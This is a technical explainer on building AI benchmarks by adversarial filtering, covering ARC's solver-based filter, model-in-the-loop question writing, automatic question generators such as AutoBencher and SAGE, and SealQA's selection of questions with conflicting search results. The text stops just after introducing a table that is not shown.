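# Building benchmarks from adversarially filtered prompts: selecting questions by confusing search results and model failures

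## What adversarial filtering is and how it began with defeating a search engine

Adversarial filtering is a way of building a test for AI systems by discarding the questions they can already answer. The test is usually a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Each item in the test consists of a question and its answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct even if it is wrong. The builder starts with a candidate pool, which contains every item available before any are selected for difficulty. The builder then runs a search system or a model on the pool and keeps the items on which it fails. A model used this way is called a filter model, and an item that remains is called a survivor.

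Selection of this kind affects what a score means. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and pointed out that each benchmark's items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, so how builders draw the sample strongly affects validity. The testing profession's standards, which Shepard (2016) quotes, define validity as "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. A high score on questions that survive a filter is good evidence that a system can handle questions of that kind, but the filtering can't establish whether the score is also evidence of, say, scientific reasoning.

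Builders filter questions mainly because tests become too easy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score close to its apparent ceiling and the gaps between them are no larger than the noise. It compares the top five scores on each of 60 text benchmarks and finds high or very high saturation in 29. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,500 expert-written academic questions for the same reason, after leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older test across many school and university subjects.

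Another, older reason is that when most of a test is easy, the overall score mostly reflects performance on the easy questions, so a researcher can raise it for years without improving on the hard ones. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) made this argument in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, which introduced the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, or ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles). Their benchmark is small and simple enough to follow from start to finish.

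### The two solvers behind the AI2 Reasoning Challenge

The candidate pool was 7,787 multiple-choice science questions, nearly all with four options, from school exams for children of about 8 to 13. People had written the questions and answer keys, and only the filtering was automatic. It used two programs that the same group at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle had already built to answer such exam questions. *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2016) reported that shallow methods of these two kinds, together with some simple inference over a knowledge base, reached a respectable 71.3% on fourth-grade exam questions from New York.

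The first program, the retrieval solver, looks for a sentence that states the answer outright. It searches about 50 billion tokens (words and fragments of words) of web text. For each option, it sends the question and the option to a search engine as one query. It then records the engine's score for the best-scoring sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option. It picks the option with the highest score, without interpreting any of the sentences.

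The second program, the co-occurrence solver, ignores sentences and counts which words keep company. Its measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here x is a word or short phrase from the question and y is one from the answer option. The numerator, p(x, y), is the probability that both occur in the same ten-word window of the text collection. The denominator is what that probability would be if x and y were unrelated. Suppose "barometer" occurs in one window out of 100,000 and "pressure" in one out of 1,000. Unrelated words with those frequencies would occur together in one window out of 100 million. If the two actually occur together in one out of 500,000, the ratio is 200 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is about 5.3. A PMI of zero would mean that they occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. The solver computes the PMI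 for every pairing of x and y, which can be single words, two- and three-word phrases, or phrases with a gap in them. It then averages the results for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

One actual exam question asks whether a barometer measures the speed, pressure, humidity or temperature of air. The retrieval solver finds several sentences that reveal the answer, including "A barometer measures the pressure of air molecules." The co-occurrence solver finds that "barometer" and "pressure" appear together unusually often, as do "air" and "pressure". Both solvers correctly choose pressure, so Clark and colleagues removed the question. One correct answer would have been enough to remove it, since they kept a question only if both solvers failed.

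Another question asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: lustre, mass, weight or hardness. The answer is lustre. Hardly anybody writes that one can determine a mineral's lustre by looking, so the retrieval solver finds no useful sentence. The word "mineral" occurs unusually often near "hardness" and "mass", so the co-occurrence solver favours wrong options. Because both programs fail, the filter keeps the question. A child can answer it by combining the fact that lustre is the way a surface shines with the fact that shine is visible, though the two seldom appear in the same sentence.

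### Hard for which system?

The filter kept 2,590 of the 7,787 questions, about a third. These became the Challenge Set, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. Clark and colleagues then ran several systems on the test portion of each set. DGEM, listed in the table, is a neural model that judges whether a retrieved sentence implies a given answer.

| System | Challenge Set (%) | Easy Set (%) |
|---|---|---|
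| Retrieval solver, original text | 1.02 | 74.48 |
| Co-occurrence solver, original text | 2.03 | 77.82 |
| Retrieval solver, new text | 20.26 | 62.55 |
| DGEM | 27.11 | 58.97 |
| Guessing | 25.02 | 25.02 |

The scores are near zero by design, because a question entered the Challenge Set only if both of these programs got it wrong. They are not exactly zero because a program that ties between options gets part of a point. For the third row, Clark and colleagues kept the same retrieval solver but had it search a new collection of 14 million science-related sentences. Its score on the Challenge Set rose from 1% to 20%. That is still a little below the level of guessing, probably because some of the misleading sentences were in both collections. Clark and colleagues observe that a collection of random strings would have brought the solver to about 25%. The solver would therefore do far better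 on these questions with random strings than with the original 50 billion tokens of real text, so its near-zero score reflects how the questions were selected against that program and text collection, not its general ability.

The Challenge Set was also hard for systems that had no part in the filtering. Six of them scored between 23.8% and 27.1% on it, none significantly better than guessing, while five of the six scored between 50% and 61% on the Easy Set. These systems used related methods, though. Nearly all of them began with a simple search for sentences resembling the question, so they shared the retrieval solver's weaknesses.

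A follow-up the same year, *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018), tested how much of the difficulty lay in that search. Annotators labeled Challenge questions and examined what the search engine returned. The default queries often returned irrelevant sentences, but reworded queries often found useful ones in the same collection. On a set of 47 questions, an existing reading model answered 7 correctly with sentences from the default queries and 27 with sentences the annotators had picked out. This jump overstates what a better search engine alone would have achieved, because the annotators understood the questions and so knew what to look for. Still, many questions that counted as hard were not especially hard to answer once the relevant text had been found.

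Luck also affects which questions pass the filter. If two programs guessed at random and independently among four options, both would be wrong 9 times in 16, or 56% of the time. The other 44% of questions would go into the Easy Set because at least one program guessed correctly, even if the questions were far too hard for both. Requiring every filter model to fail therefore excludes some hard questions, and each added model excludes more.

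The table also supports the complaint about averages. Weighted by the number of test questions in each set, the retrieval solver with the new text scores 48.6% overall and DGEM scores 48.4%. Someone who saw only those totals would think both solvers were mediocre at science, and would not know that neither did better than random guessing on a third of the questions.

The Challenge Set did not stay hard. In 2016 the best AI system scored only 59.3% on an eighth-grade science exam. By 2019 the institute's own system, Aristo, was scoring over 90% on the multiple-choice questions without diagrams in New York's eighth-grade exam. In *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams*, Clark, Etzioni and colleagues (2019) credit language models, which had largely displaced the older methods and also gave the best results on the ARC Challenge questions. Some of the remaining difficulty came from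 the way people ran the test. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, showed that many laboratories had been scoring each option separately, without showing the model the others. When Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, saw all the options together, its Challenge score rose from 64% to 93%. Using another language model to sort the questions, Borchmann estimated that 31% of the Challenge Set and 21% of the Easy Set are nearly unanswerable without comparing the options. For example, nobody can say whether a puppy has the greatest mass without knowing what the other options are. The original solvers had also scored options one at a time, which is probably why such questions passed the filter in large numbers, though nobody set out to test the ability to compare.

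### Three places where a filter can act

ARC's retrieval solver did little more than convert a search engine's scores into an answer, so its wrong answers came from the search results. Later benchmark builders have filtered more directly by inspecting what a web search returns for each question. SealQA, for instance, collects questions whose search results conflict or are unhelpful. This kind of filter selects questions for which search returns bad evidence, but a model may still answer them easily from memory.

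More commonly, the filter checks only a model's final answer, not how the model reached it. *KMMMU* (2026), a benchmark of Korean exam questions with images, started with 68,214 questions and ran four models in sequence, removing whatever each one answered correctly. This left 3,466 questions, about one in twenty. The filtering was automatic, but the answer keys came from the exam sources and people checked the items separately. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes a similar rule for the part of its test that covers factual recall, keeping only questions that none of five models answered correctly. All five were open-weight models, chosen so that the proprietary models to be ranked would not affect which questions were kept. An algorithm called AFLite also filters by answers, but it repeatedly trains small classifiers to find items that are too predictable.

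The third place to apply the filter is while a person is writing the question. In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), paid writers read a short passage and wrote a statement that was definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither, given the passage. A model judged the statement immediately, and the writer saw the probabilities it assigned. If the model was right, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model. Writers could learn from the model's responses what fooled it, so the filter influenced how new items were written as well as which ones were kept. As with ARC, the resulting items depend on the model used to filter them. The first-round model scored 0.0% on that round's test set, by design, while RoBERTa, a newer model trained on the same data, scored 47.6%,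 with chance at 33%.

Humanity's Last Exam combines the last two arrangements. Experts wrote the questions, and a question could go to human reviewers only if several leading models failed it. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 reached review. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the organisers encouraged contributors to rework the question, for example by changing the number of options.

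Wherever the filter is applied, it brings three risks. The first is artefacts, which are regularities in how people made or filtered the items that a system can exploit without having the ability being tested. The second is overfitting to the filter, where the surviving items disproportionately target one model's particular weaknesses. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (2020) explains that if the first-round model was bad at handling numbers, that round would contain a large share of numerical items. The third is unclear ground truth. If an item's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked as failing, so the filter keeps the item. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found 16 whose answer keys were incorrect or physically impossible, even though those questions had already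 passed expert review.

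## Generating candidate questions automatically

A filter can only choose among the questions in the candidate pool, so a builder first has to decide which population of questions the benchmark should represent. It might be questions people type into a search engine, questions about facts in an encyclopaedia, or questions a company's staff would ask about its documents. Filtering a pool of exam questions won't make it resemble any of these.

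Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 27% used convenience sampling, which means reusing items that are readily available, and only 17% used random or stratified sampling. One of their examples is AIME, an American mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a benchmark that reuses the questions gives little evidence about arithmetic with awkward numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the intended population and use before treating a difference in scores as a difference in ability.

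The most direct way to represent users is to take their own questions. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots. Software sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it showed, such as specificity and the need for expertise. The researchers discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics that averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics. The final 500 prompts aren't a representative sample of what users ask, because the scoring favoured technical problems and gave low marks to topics such as "Flirty Texting Strategies".

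Users also don't supply answer keys, so this benchmark needs another model to judge which of two responses is better. Filtering for questions that models get wrong requires an answer key, which a generator can supply when it writes a question from a known source.

### Building questions from documents and databases

*The FACTS Leaderboard*, Google's group of tests for factual accuracy, includes FACTS Search, a set of 1,884 questions for models that can use a web search tool. People wrote 328 of the questions, and three automatic procedures produced the other 1,556. Each procedure starts from material that contains the answer.

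Each question in the largest group, Wiki Two-Hop (932 questions), describes its subject instead of naming it. A program extracts questions and answers from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles and keeps those about obscure subjects. It then replaces the subject's name with a description from Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of people, places and things and the relations between them. A question about John Lennon's birthplace, for example, becomes one about the birthplace of Yoko Ono's spouse. The correct answer stays the same, but finding it now takes two steps, or hops: identifying the person and looking up the birthplace. Even before filtering for difficulty, Gemini models answered only 30% of these questions without search and 38% with it.

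The typical defect is a description that fits more than one thing. The Lennon example has this defect because Ono married three times, and her first husband, the composer Toshi Ichiyanagi, came from Kobe. A description can also be precise but unnatural. One published question identifies a drug only by its number in the DrugBank database, which most people wouldn't do.

For Wiki Multi-Doc (268 questions), a program picks a Wikipedia article, ranks other articles by their similarity to it, and keeps only those in the middle of the ranking. It drops the most similar articles because they are likely to repeat the same facts, so one article would be enough, and the least similar because they have no sensible connection to the starting article. Gemini then writes a question that a reader can answer only by combining the starting article with at least one of the middle-ranked ones. A model prompted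 to act as a critic discards the question if it makes no sense without the articles or if the articles don't strictly support the answer. The critic can catch an invented answer, but not an error in Wikipedia or a second valid answer elsewhere on the web.

Questions of this kind tend to be contrived. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers from the 1960 Olympics, which is 5821. Answering it requires several documents, but hardly anyone would want to know the sum, and an error in any of the birth years would make the answer key wrong.

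KG Hops (356 questions) uses the Knowledge Graph instead of documents. It joins common queries, such as the films an actor appeared in, to others, such as a film's release date, and adds a function such as a maximum. One resulting question asks which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first, with *Grave of the Vampire* as the answer key. The key comes from the database, so no model can invent it, but it is reliable only if the database is complete. A single missing film could make the key wrong even if every record were accurate.

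A model's answer is only a silver label until people have checked it. Most of the writing for FACTS Search was automatic, but three people independently checked every item, including those written by people. They searched the web to confirm the answer, looked for other correct answers, and considered whether the answer was likely to change within five years. An item stayed only if all three approved it on every count.

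### Searching for what models find hard

The FACTS procedures write a question and test its difficulty afterwards. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, made difficulty a goal of the generation itself. Their program searches for a topic whose questions maximise this objective:

J = novelty + β₁ × difficulty + β₂ × separability

Difficulty is 1 minus the accuracy of the best model tested. Separability is the average distance between each model's accuracy and the mean accuracy. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and the accuracies that a linear regression predicts from their scores on older benchmarks. It is high when the new questions rank the models in an unexpected order. Li and colleagues set β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 10 so that the three terms would have similar scales. They also required topics to be salient, which for factual questions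 meant having a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

On history, AutoBencher's questions had a difficulty of 0.44, meaning the best model scored 56%, compared with about 90% on MMLU's history questions. Their separability was 0.042, so the two terms add 0.44 + 10 × 0.042 = 0.86 to the objective. A set in which every answer key was wrong would add about 1, because all models would score about zero, giving a difficulty of about 1 and a separability of about 0. The novelty term might offset this difference, but no term in the objective distinguishes hard questions from flawed ones.

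The program therefore has to prevent broken questions as it writes them. GPT-4, the question writer, receives reference material that the tested models lack. For factual questions, this material is a set of Wikipedia articles. For mathematics, it is a set of Python libraries. GPT-4 writes code along with each mathematics question, and the program runs the code to get the correct answer. This lets a model write questions that it could not reliably answer unaided. ChatGPT scored over 97% on an earlier benchmark whose questions a model had written from memory, but about 60% on AutoBencher's questions.

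The search runs for eight rounds. In each round, GPT-4 proposes five topics and the program drops any that aren't salient. GPT-4 then writes 50 questions on each remaining topic, and one model answers them. The program adds each topic and the model's accuracy on it to a running list (important events in the Second World War, 90%; the history of science, 70%), which it gives to GPT-4 before the next round. After the last round, the program computes the full objective for every topic, using all the models, and generates a larger set of questions on the topic that scores best. A run costs about $15. Without the list, the difficulty on history was 0.26 instead of 0.44.

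Crowd workers found wrong answer keys in about 5% of the items, ranging from 3% in mathematics and economics to 7.2% in science. Some of the published examples are also flawed because they make sense only to someone looking at the source. The key for one question, "What major advantage did Fordism bring to industrial production?", is a reduced need for manpower, so a model that named lower prices could lose the mark. Gemini Pro fell from an average rank of 6 on human-written economics questions to 16 on Fordism. Li and colleagues interpret this as a gap in its knowledge, but some of the drop may be due to keys like this one.

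*ArenaBencher* (Liu, Dineen and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing benchmark and makes each item harder. GPT-4o describes the ability that an item tests and writes five variants with answers. It then checks its own variants and rejects any that have a wrong answer or no longer test the same ability. Three models from a pool of six attempt the remaining variants, and the program keeps the three variants with the worst average results. These become examples in the prompt for the next round, and after three rounds the hardest variant replaces the original item. Averaging over several models should make the choice depend less on one model's quirks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, fell from 74% to 26%. It fell only to 41% when a single model supplied the feedback.

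Liu and colleagues want the new items to separate models well and to be fair, meaning that failures fall evenly across the models. These goals are opposites by their definitions, because fairness equals 100% minus separability. On GSM8K, fairness rose from 84.8% to 87.8% while separability fell from 15.2 to 12.2 points.

Three annotators examined 100 of the rewritten GSM8K problems and found 96 correct and 95 faithful to the original aim. In one published failure, the new version left out the time limit needed to compare a speed with a distance, so the problem had no solution. The selection rule is more likely to pick flawed problems like this one.

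A score shows that a question was too easy but not why, so *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the question writer a full record of how another model tried to answer. The method is mainly meant to produce training data for search agents, models that search repeatedly before answering, but it could also fill a candidate pool. The writer receives a random Wikipedia article and a target number of searches, looks for related material, and drafts a question with a key. A search agent then attempts the question four times. The draft passes if at least one attempt reaches the key and the shortest successful attempt used at least the target number of searches. Otherwise the writer sees the agent's searches alongside its own and tries again.

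With targets of three to seven searches, 18% of first drafts passed. After three rounds of feedback, 50% passed, but most of the gain came from having more tries, because writing a new question each time without feedback reached 47%. Feedback helped more when the target was high.

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also served as writer and agent, sort the failures by cause. Of the drafts that were too easy, 35% needed facts that appeared in the same document, and another 21% needed separate documents that a single search could find. The middle-ranked rule in Wiki Multi-Doc makes such overlaps less likely, but a builder has to run the search to be sure of avoiding them. Of the drafts counted as incorrect, 74% failed because the agent missed a document or reasoned badly. The other 26% involved a writer's error or an ambiguous question.

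SAGE discards every item that the agent never solves. This is reasonable for training data, but it is the reverse of adversarial filtering and removes many of the valid items that would be most useful in a hard test. If a benchmark builder kept the unsolved items, about one in four would be defective, by these figures.

### Borrowed wording and leaked answers

A model that writes questions from a source passage can easily reuse the passage's words. A search engine can then find the passage by matching those words, much as the retrieval solver did with ARC's barometer question. *CoverSynth* (Sharma, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes test questions about an organisation's documents and includes checks against this.

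One check measures the word overlap between the question and the passage, and triggers a rewrite if it exceeds 0.5. A model called the "own-words" critic then flags distinctive phrases copied from the passage, but allows the field's ordinary vocabulary. It also flags questions that offer the answer as one of their options. For example, a question that asks whether to use the household-income test or the individual-income test only requires the reader to choose, so by the critic's standard it is better to ask which income test applies.

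These checks can trigger a rewrite but can't reject a question. CoverSynth rejects a draft that still fails any of three stricter checks after two repairs. A program must find every supporting quotation word for word in its source. A model playing the intended user must rate the question as realistic. A verifier model must judge that the quotations are sufficient and that the question neither reveals the answer nor points to where it is written. The word-for-word search guarantees that the evidence exists, but a model still judges whether the answer follows from it.

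Sharma and colleagues tested a panel of search systems on RepLiQA, a collection of invented documents with human-written questions. Every system found all the necessary documents for 91% of the human-written questions, but for only 12% of the generated ones. This may be partly because the generated questions borrow less wording from the documents. The systems also had more to find, since 72 of the 100 answerable generated questions need more than one document, while each human-written question relies on a single passage.

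### How generated questions compare with human-written ones

Generating questions is much cheaper than having experts write them. GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written science questions, cost over $120,000, according to Li, Chiang and colleagues, who spent about $500 selecting their own. An automatic update of *MMBench-Live* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, takes one to two hours and costs about $30. Such figures usually exclude the cost of human checking. For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) paid $1,744 for 1,242 human answers to identify which generated questions had a clear correct answer.

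Their study directly compared generated questions with human-written ones from two reading tests, CondaQA, which is about negation, and DROP, which is about reasoning with quantities. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions for passages from these tests, following the same criteria. After several revisions of the prompts, one researcher judged 73% of the generated CondaQA questions and 89% of the generated DROP questions valid. The team then tested five models, keeping a generated question only if it had passed this review and at least two of three people agreed on its answer. The CondaQA figures below are accuracies, and the DROP figures measure word overlap between the response and the answer key.

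| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

Every model did better on the generated questions than on the original ones. The order of the models stayed the same on DROP, but GPT-4o went from last to first on CondaQA. Some of the gap on DROP may exist because the people who wrote the original questions had to find ones that an older reading model, BiDAF, could not answer, while the generated questions were not filtered this way. CondaQA's guidelines did not require such filtering, and the gap there is smaller for every model.

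The evidence that generated questions sound natural is weaker. Sixteen language researchers compared pairs of questions and preferred the generated ones slightly more often, but they were judging how well each question followed the guidelines, not how natural it sounded. Gill and colleagues suspect that the researchers preferred the generated questions for their simplicity. The human-written CondaQA questions were also considerably longer. Simplicity and uniform phrasing may be patterns left by the generator, which a model could learn to exploit.

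A generator has an advantage in topic coverage because a program can direct it to neglected areas. Sharma and colleagues grouped the contents of three document collections by subject and counted the groups that no question touched. The human-made reference sets missed 31% to 57% of the groups, while CoverSynth's sets missed 0% to 18%. CoverSynth's questions are therefore spread widely over the documents, but users may not ask about those subjects in the same proportions.

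Generated answer keys can be about as reliable as human ones. AutoBencher's 5% error rate is close to the rates that *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites for GSM8K (5%) and MMLU (6.5%), and people who checked samples from *MMBench-Live* found 96% of the answers correct. These rates were measured before adversarial filtering, which raises the share of wrong answers. Quality also varies greatly between sets. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), an audit of Icelandic tests, found fewer than half of the sampled items in MultiWikiQA-IS acceptable. A set whose generated items people had verified and corrected did much better, though it still contained errors.

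Question quality also depends on which model writes the questions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had several models write 16,669 items and kept 14,893 after automatic checks for ambiguity, wrong answer keys and broken rules. The share removed ranged from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen model. Among the items that were kept, those from writers with more rejections tended to be worse at telling strong models from weak ones (a correlation of −0.62). This correlation is suggestive at best because it rests on only six writers, but the writer with the fewest rejected items did produce the questions that separated models most clearly. Zheng and colleagues conclude that many question sets look hard because their items are invalid or ambiguous.

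## Measuring how confusing the search results are

A builder with a pool of questions and answer keys can run each question through a search engine before any model attempts it. The results may state the correct answer, mix it with wrong ones, or leave it out. Many builders combine this check with filtering by model failure. People have judged most of the search results.

### Checking the first page of results

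The simplest rule is to reject a question if its answer is on the first page of search results. For OpenAI's BrowseComp (2025), a set of questions about facts that are hard to find on the web, the question writers ran five simple Google searches per question and checked that the answer wasn't on any of the first pages.

Hard Tail, the human-written part of FACTS Search, has a similar rule. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the question writers looked for questions with no one-step answer on the first page of search results, or whose answer did not exist on the web as ready-made text. They also checked that Gemini 1.5 failed even when it could search. One of their questions asks how many solo studio albums the person with the most-followed Instagram account in 2017 had released before reaching that position, and the reference answer is two.

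This rule is easy to apply, but it is a weak test of whether search results are confusing. An answer missing from the first page may be on the second page, or on the first page for a slightly different query. Boratko and colleagues found that the wording of a query mattered a lot for ARC. The first page may also contain nothing misleading and lack the answer only because the question takes two searches, as the Instagram question does. A model that searches repeatedly can get past both obstacles. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.4 searches per question on FACTS Search as a whole and answered 84% correctly.

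For Wiki Multi-Doc, one of the automatically generated parts of FACTS Search, the builders used a stricter rule and discarded every question that Gemini answered correctly using standard web search tools. This removes most questions with easily found answers, but Gemini's failure on a question is no longer good evidence about the search results. Gemini might have found all three boxers' birth years and added them up wrongly, or its answer might have been right and the answer key wrong.

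The builders then filtered all four parts of FACTS Search to exclude questions that a model can answer from memory. They removed any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered correctly without searching.

A question can also pass the first-page rule because the search engine has nothing on the subject. To prevent this, *MiroEval* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, requires at least three results from at least two websites, which cut 180 generated queries to 152. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related check, in which the developers dropped questions that depended on pages their search tool could not reach, because search engines do not all index the same pages. This difference also affects any rule that uses one engine to select questions for models that search with another. For example, the people who verified the FACTS Search answers used Google, while the models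 on the leaderboard use Brave Search.

### How people built SealQA

SealQA is the best-known attempt to collect questions specifically for their confusing search results. A team at Virginia Tech released it in 2025 and revised the paper in March 2026. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which people did nearly everything. Six researchers in natural language processing worked on the benchmark for eight months. Each question took about 45 minutes to draft and more than an hour in total, and the team abandoned many ideas because leading models could handle them.

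The writers first studied a varied set of examples. Each question they wrote needed a single clear answer, so they asked "on what date" instead of "when". At least one web page had to support the answer, and if the answer could change, that page had to be regularly updated. The question also had to sound natural and bring up ambiguous, conflicting or misleading results in a search engine such as Google.

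One question asks for the most recent award that Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won together for their work on neural networks. Most search results feature the 2018 Turing Award because it is the most famous, but the answer key gives the 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering. The pages about the Turing Award may be accurate, and they mislead only a reader who overlooks the words "most recent". Another question, about the valency of mercury in mercury(I) chloride, relies on a real error, the common belief that valency and oxidation state are the same.

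The writers labelled each question by the search results they expected. "Conflicting" meant a mixture of correct and misleading answers, and "unhelpful" meant no correct answer. The accuracies Pham and colleagues report for each group imply that 144 of the 254 questions are labelled conflicting and 110 unhelpful. These labels are judgements about what a search will typically return, not measurements. A question with one misleading page in ten results gets the same label as a question with nine.

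The writers also explained each answer and kept revising the question until several models had failed it repeatedly. Two or more graduate-level reviewers then checked the question, and an expert had to approve it. The team verified the supporting pages, the answers and the clarity of the wording in further rounds of cleaning. They excluded questions whose answers change too often. For each remaining question, they recorded when the answer last changed and when to check it again. Even so, about a quarter of the questions have answers that typically change within a year.

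The need for reasoning also makes these questions hard, in addition to confusing search results. The team classed 72% of them as needing advanced reasoning, such as counting or combining several sources. One question asks what a father owes for his two sons' summer courses at Virginia Tech, with 6 credit hours at the resident rate for one son and 8 at the non-resident rate for the other. The answer, $14,746, takes a short calculation from the university's published rates, so a model could get it wrong even if none of the pages it found were misleading.

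### LongSeal and the search for hard negatives

LongSeal uses the same 254 questions but supplies the documents, so every model reads the same text. One document supports the answer and comes from the pages the writers cited. The others are hard negatives, which look relevant but don't help answer the question.

To collect these hard negatives, software extracted the main text from the top ten Google results for each question. It then retrieved ten more pages from before 2023 to add older and possibly conflicting information. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote three related queries for each question, and the software collected pages for those too. Removing duplicates and documents longer than 10,000 tokens left up to 50 hard negatives per question.

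Some of these pages contained the correct answer, so GPT-4o mini checked them and discarded any from which a reader might infer it. The software then inserted the supporting document at a random position among the rest. The collection has more than 7,600 documents, about 30 per question.

This leak filter makes LongSeal harder than the web searches it was built from. Several pages on the web may give the correct answer to a question with conflicting results, but only one document in LongSeal should. Pham and colleagues tested models with 12, 20 and 30 hard negatives, so the supporting document was one of 13 in the easiest setting (8%) and one of 31 in the hardest (3%). The filter's mistakes could make the test easier. If GPT-4o mini misses a leak, the model being tested gets a second correct source. If it is too cautious, it removes the pages that come closest to the answer, which are often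 the most confusing.

Luo and Abudukelimu (2026) relied instead on manual review for *MUDDLE*, a 270-question test of long documents. Reviewers recorded whether any hard negative leaked the answer, duplicated another or strayed off topic, and whether general knowledge was enough to answer the question. Luo and Abudukelimu also prepared versions with randomly chosen documents in place of the hard negatives. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of confusing content from the effect of having more to read. In LongSeal, going from 12 to 30 hard negatives increases both the confusing content and the amount to read.

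*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) collects hard negatives on a larger scale and lets models search them. GPT-4o split each BrowseComp question into about seven simpler queries, and a Google search service returned up to 100 results for each. The final collection holds 100,195 documents for 830 questions. On average, a question has about 76 negatives and six documents with evidence. Since the collection is fixed, a builder can rerun a search later and get the same results.

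### Turning search results into numbers

SealQA's labels took months of expert work. A program could produce a rougher version for thousands of questions in four steps:

1. Send the question to a search engine and save the full text of the top k pages, for example ten.
2. Show a model the question and one page at a time, without the answer key, and have it extract the page's answer or report that there isn't one.
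3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "17 June" and "June 17th".
4. Compare the groups with the answer key and calculate three numbers.

The first number is the share of all k pages that support the key. The second is the share behind the most common wrong answer. The third is the entropy of the answers, which measures how divided the pages are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the proportion of pages that give answer i, counting only pages that give an answer. Entropy is 0 bits when all these pages agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. It can exceed 1 bit when there are more than two answers.

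Suppose that three of ten pages give the correct answer, five agree on one wrong answer, and two are silent. The key has a share of 3/10 = 0.3 and the wrong answer has 5/10 = 0.5. Eight pages give an answer, so the proportions for the entropy are 3/8 and 5/8:

H = −(0.375 × log₂ 0.375 + 0.625 × log₂ 0.625) = 0.53 + 0.42 = 0.95 bits

A builder might keep this question because the wrong answer's share is 0.2 higher than the correct answer's. The builder could also use these shares to reproduce SealQA's labels. Results are unhelpful if the correct answer's share is zero, and conflicting if both the correct answer and a wrong answer have support.

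People have already done this kind of page-by-page comparison. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) treat a question as having conflicting evidence if answering it from each page separately gives at least two different answers, even if all of them are wrong. They took 1,510 questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, retrieved up to ten Google results for each, and paid crowd workers to compare the results. One question was when Kendrick Lamar's first album came out, and different results suggested 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s.

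The results conflicted for 25% of the questions. They gave at least three different answers for 10% of the questions and at least four for 3%. In 29% of the conflicting cases, at least half the pages supported the same answer. A wrong answer can therefore have that much support in at most about 7% of all the questions (0.25 × 0.29), and the true figure is lower because the leading answer is often correct. From 1,000 ordinary questions, a builder could expect to find no more than about 70 like the worked example.

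The crowd workers also had to choose the correct answer, and the reason they gave most often was that most of the pages supported it. This is reasonable for ordinary questions, but a builder looking for misleading results needs an answer key from another source, such as the document or database from which a program generated the question. If the key is always the answer that most pages support, the filter will never find a question on which most pages are wrong.

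Shares are also less sensitive to misread pages than a yes-or-no test for conflict. Suppose the extracting model misreads 5% of pages, each time producing a wrong answer. If eight pages all give the same answer, the chance that it misreads at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. A single misreading would make the yes-or-no test report a conflict that does not exist, but would change the shares by only 0.1. People make such errors too. When one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement with the crowd workers on whether there was a conflict was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

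*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), which also collected the top ten Google results for its questions, found that the short extracts on a results page often left out context needed to resolve a conflict, so the first step requires full pages. The paper also notes that a contentious question won't necessarily produce disagreement among the top ten results, so a builder has to run the search to check.

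### What the numbers miss

The table shows the three numbers for several possible sets of ten results. Two pages are silent in every case.

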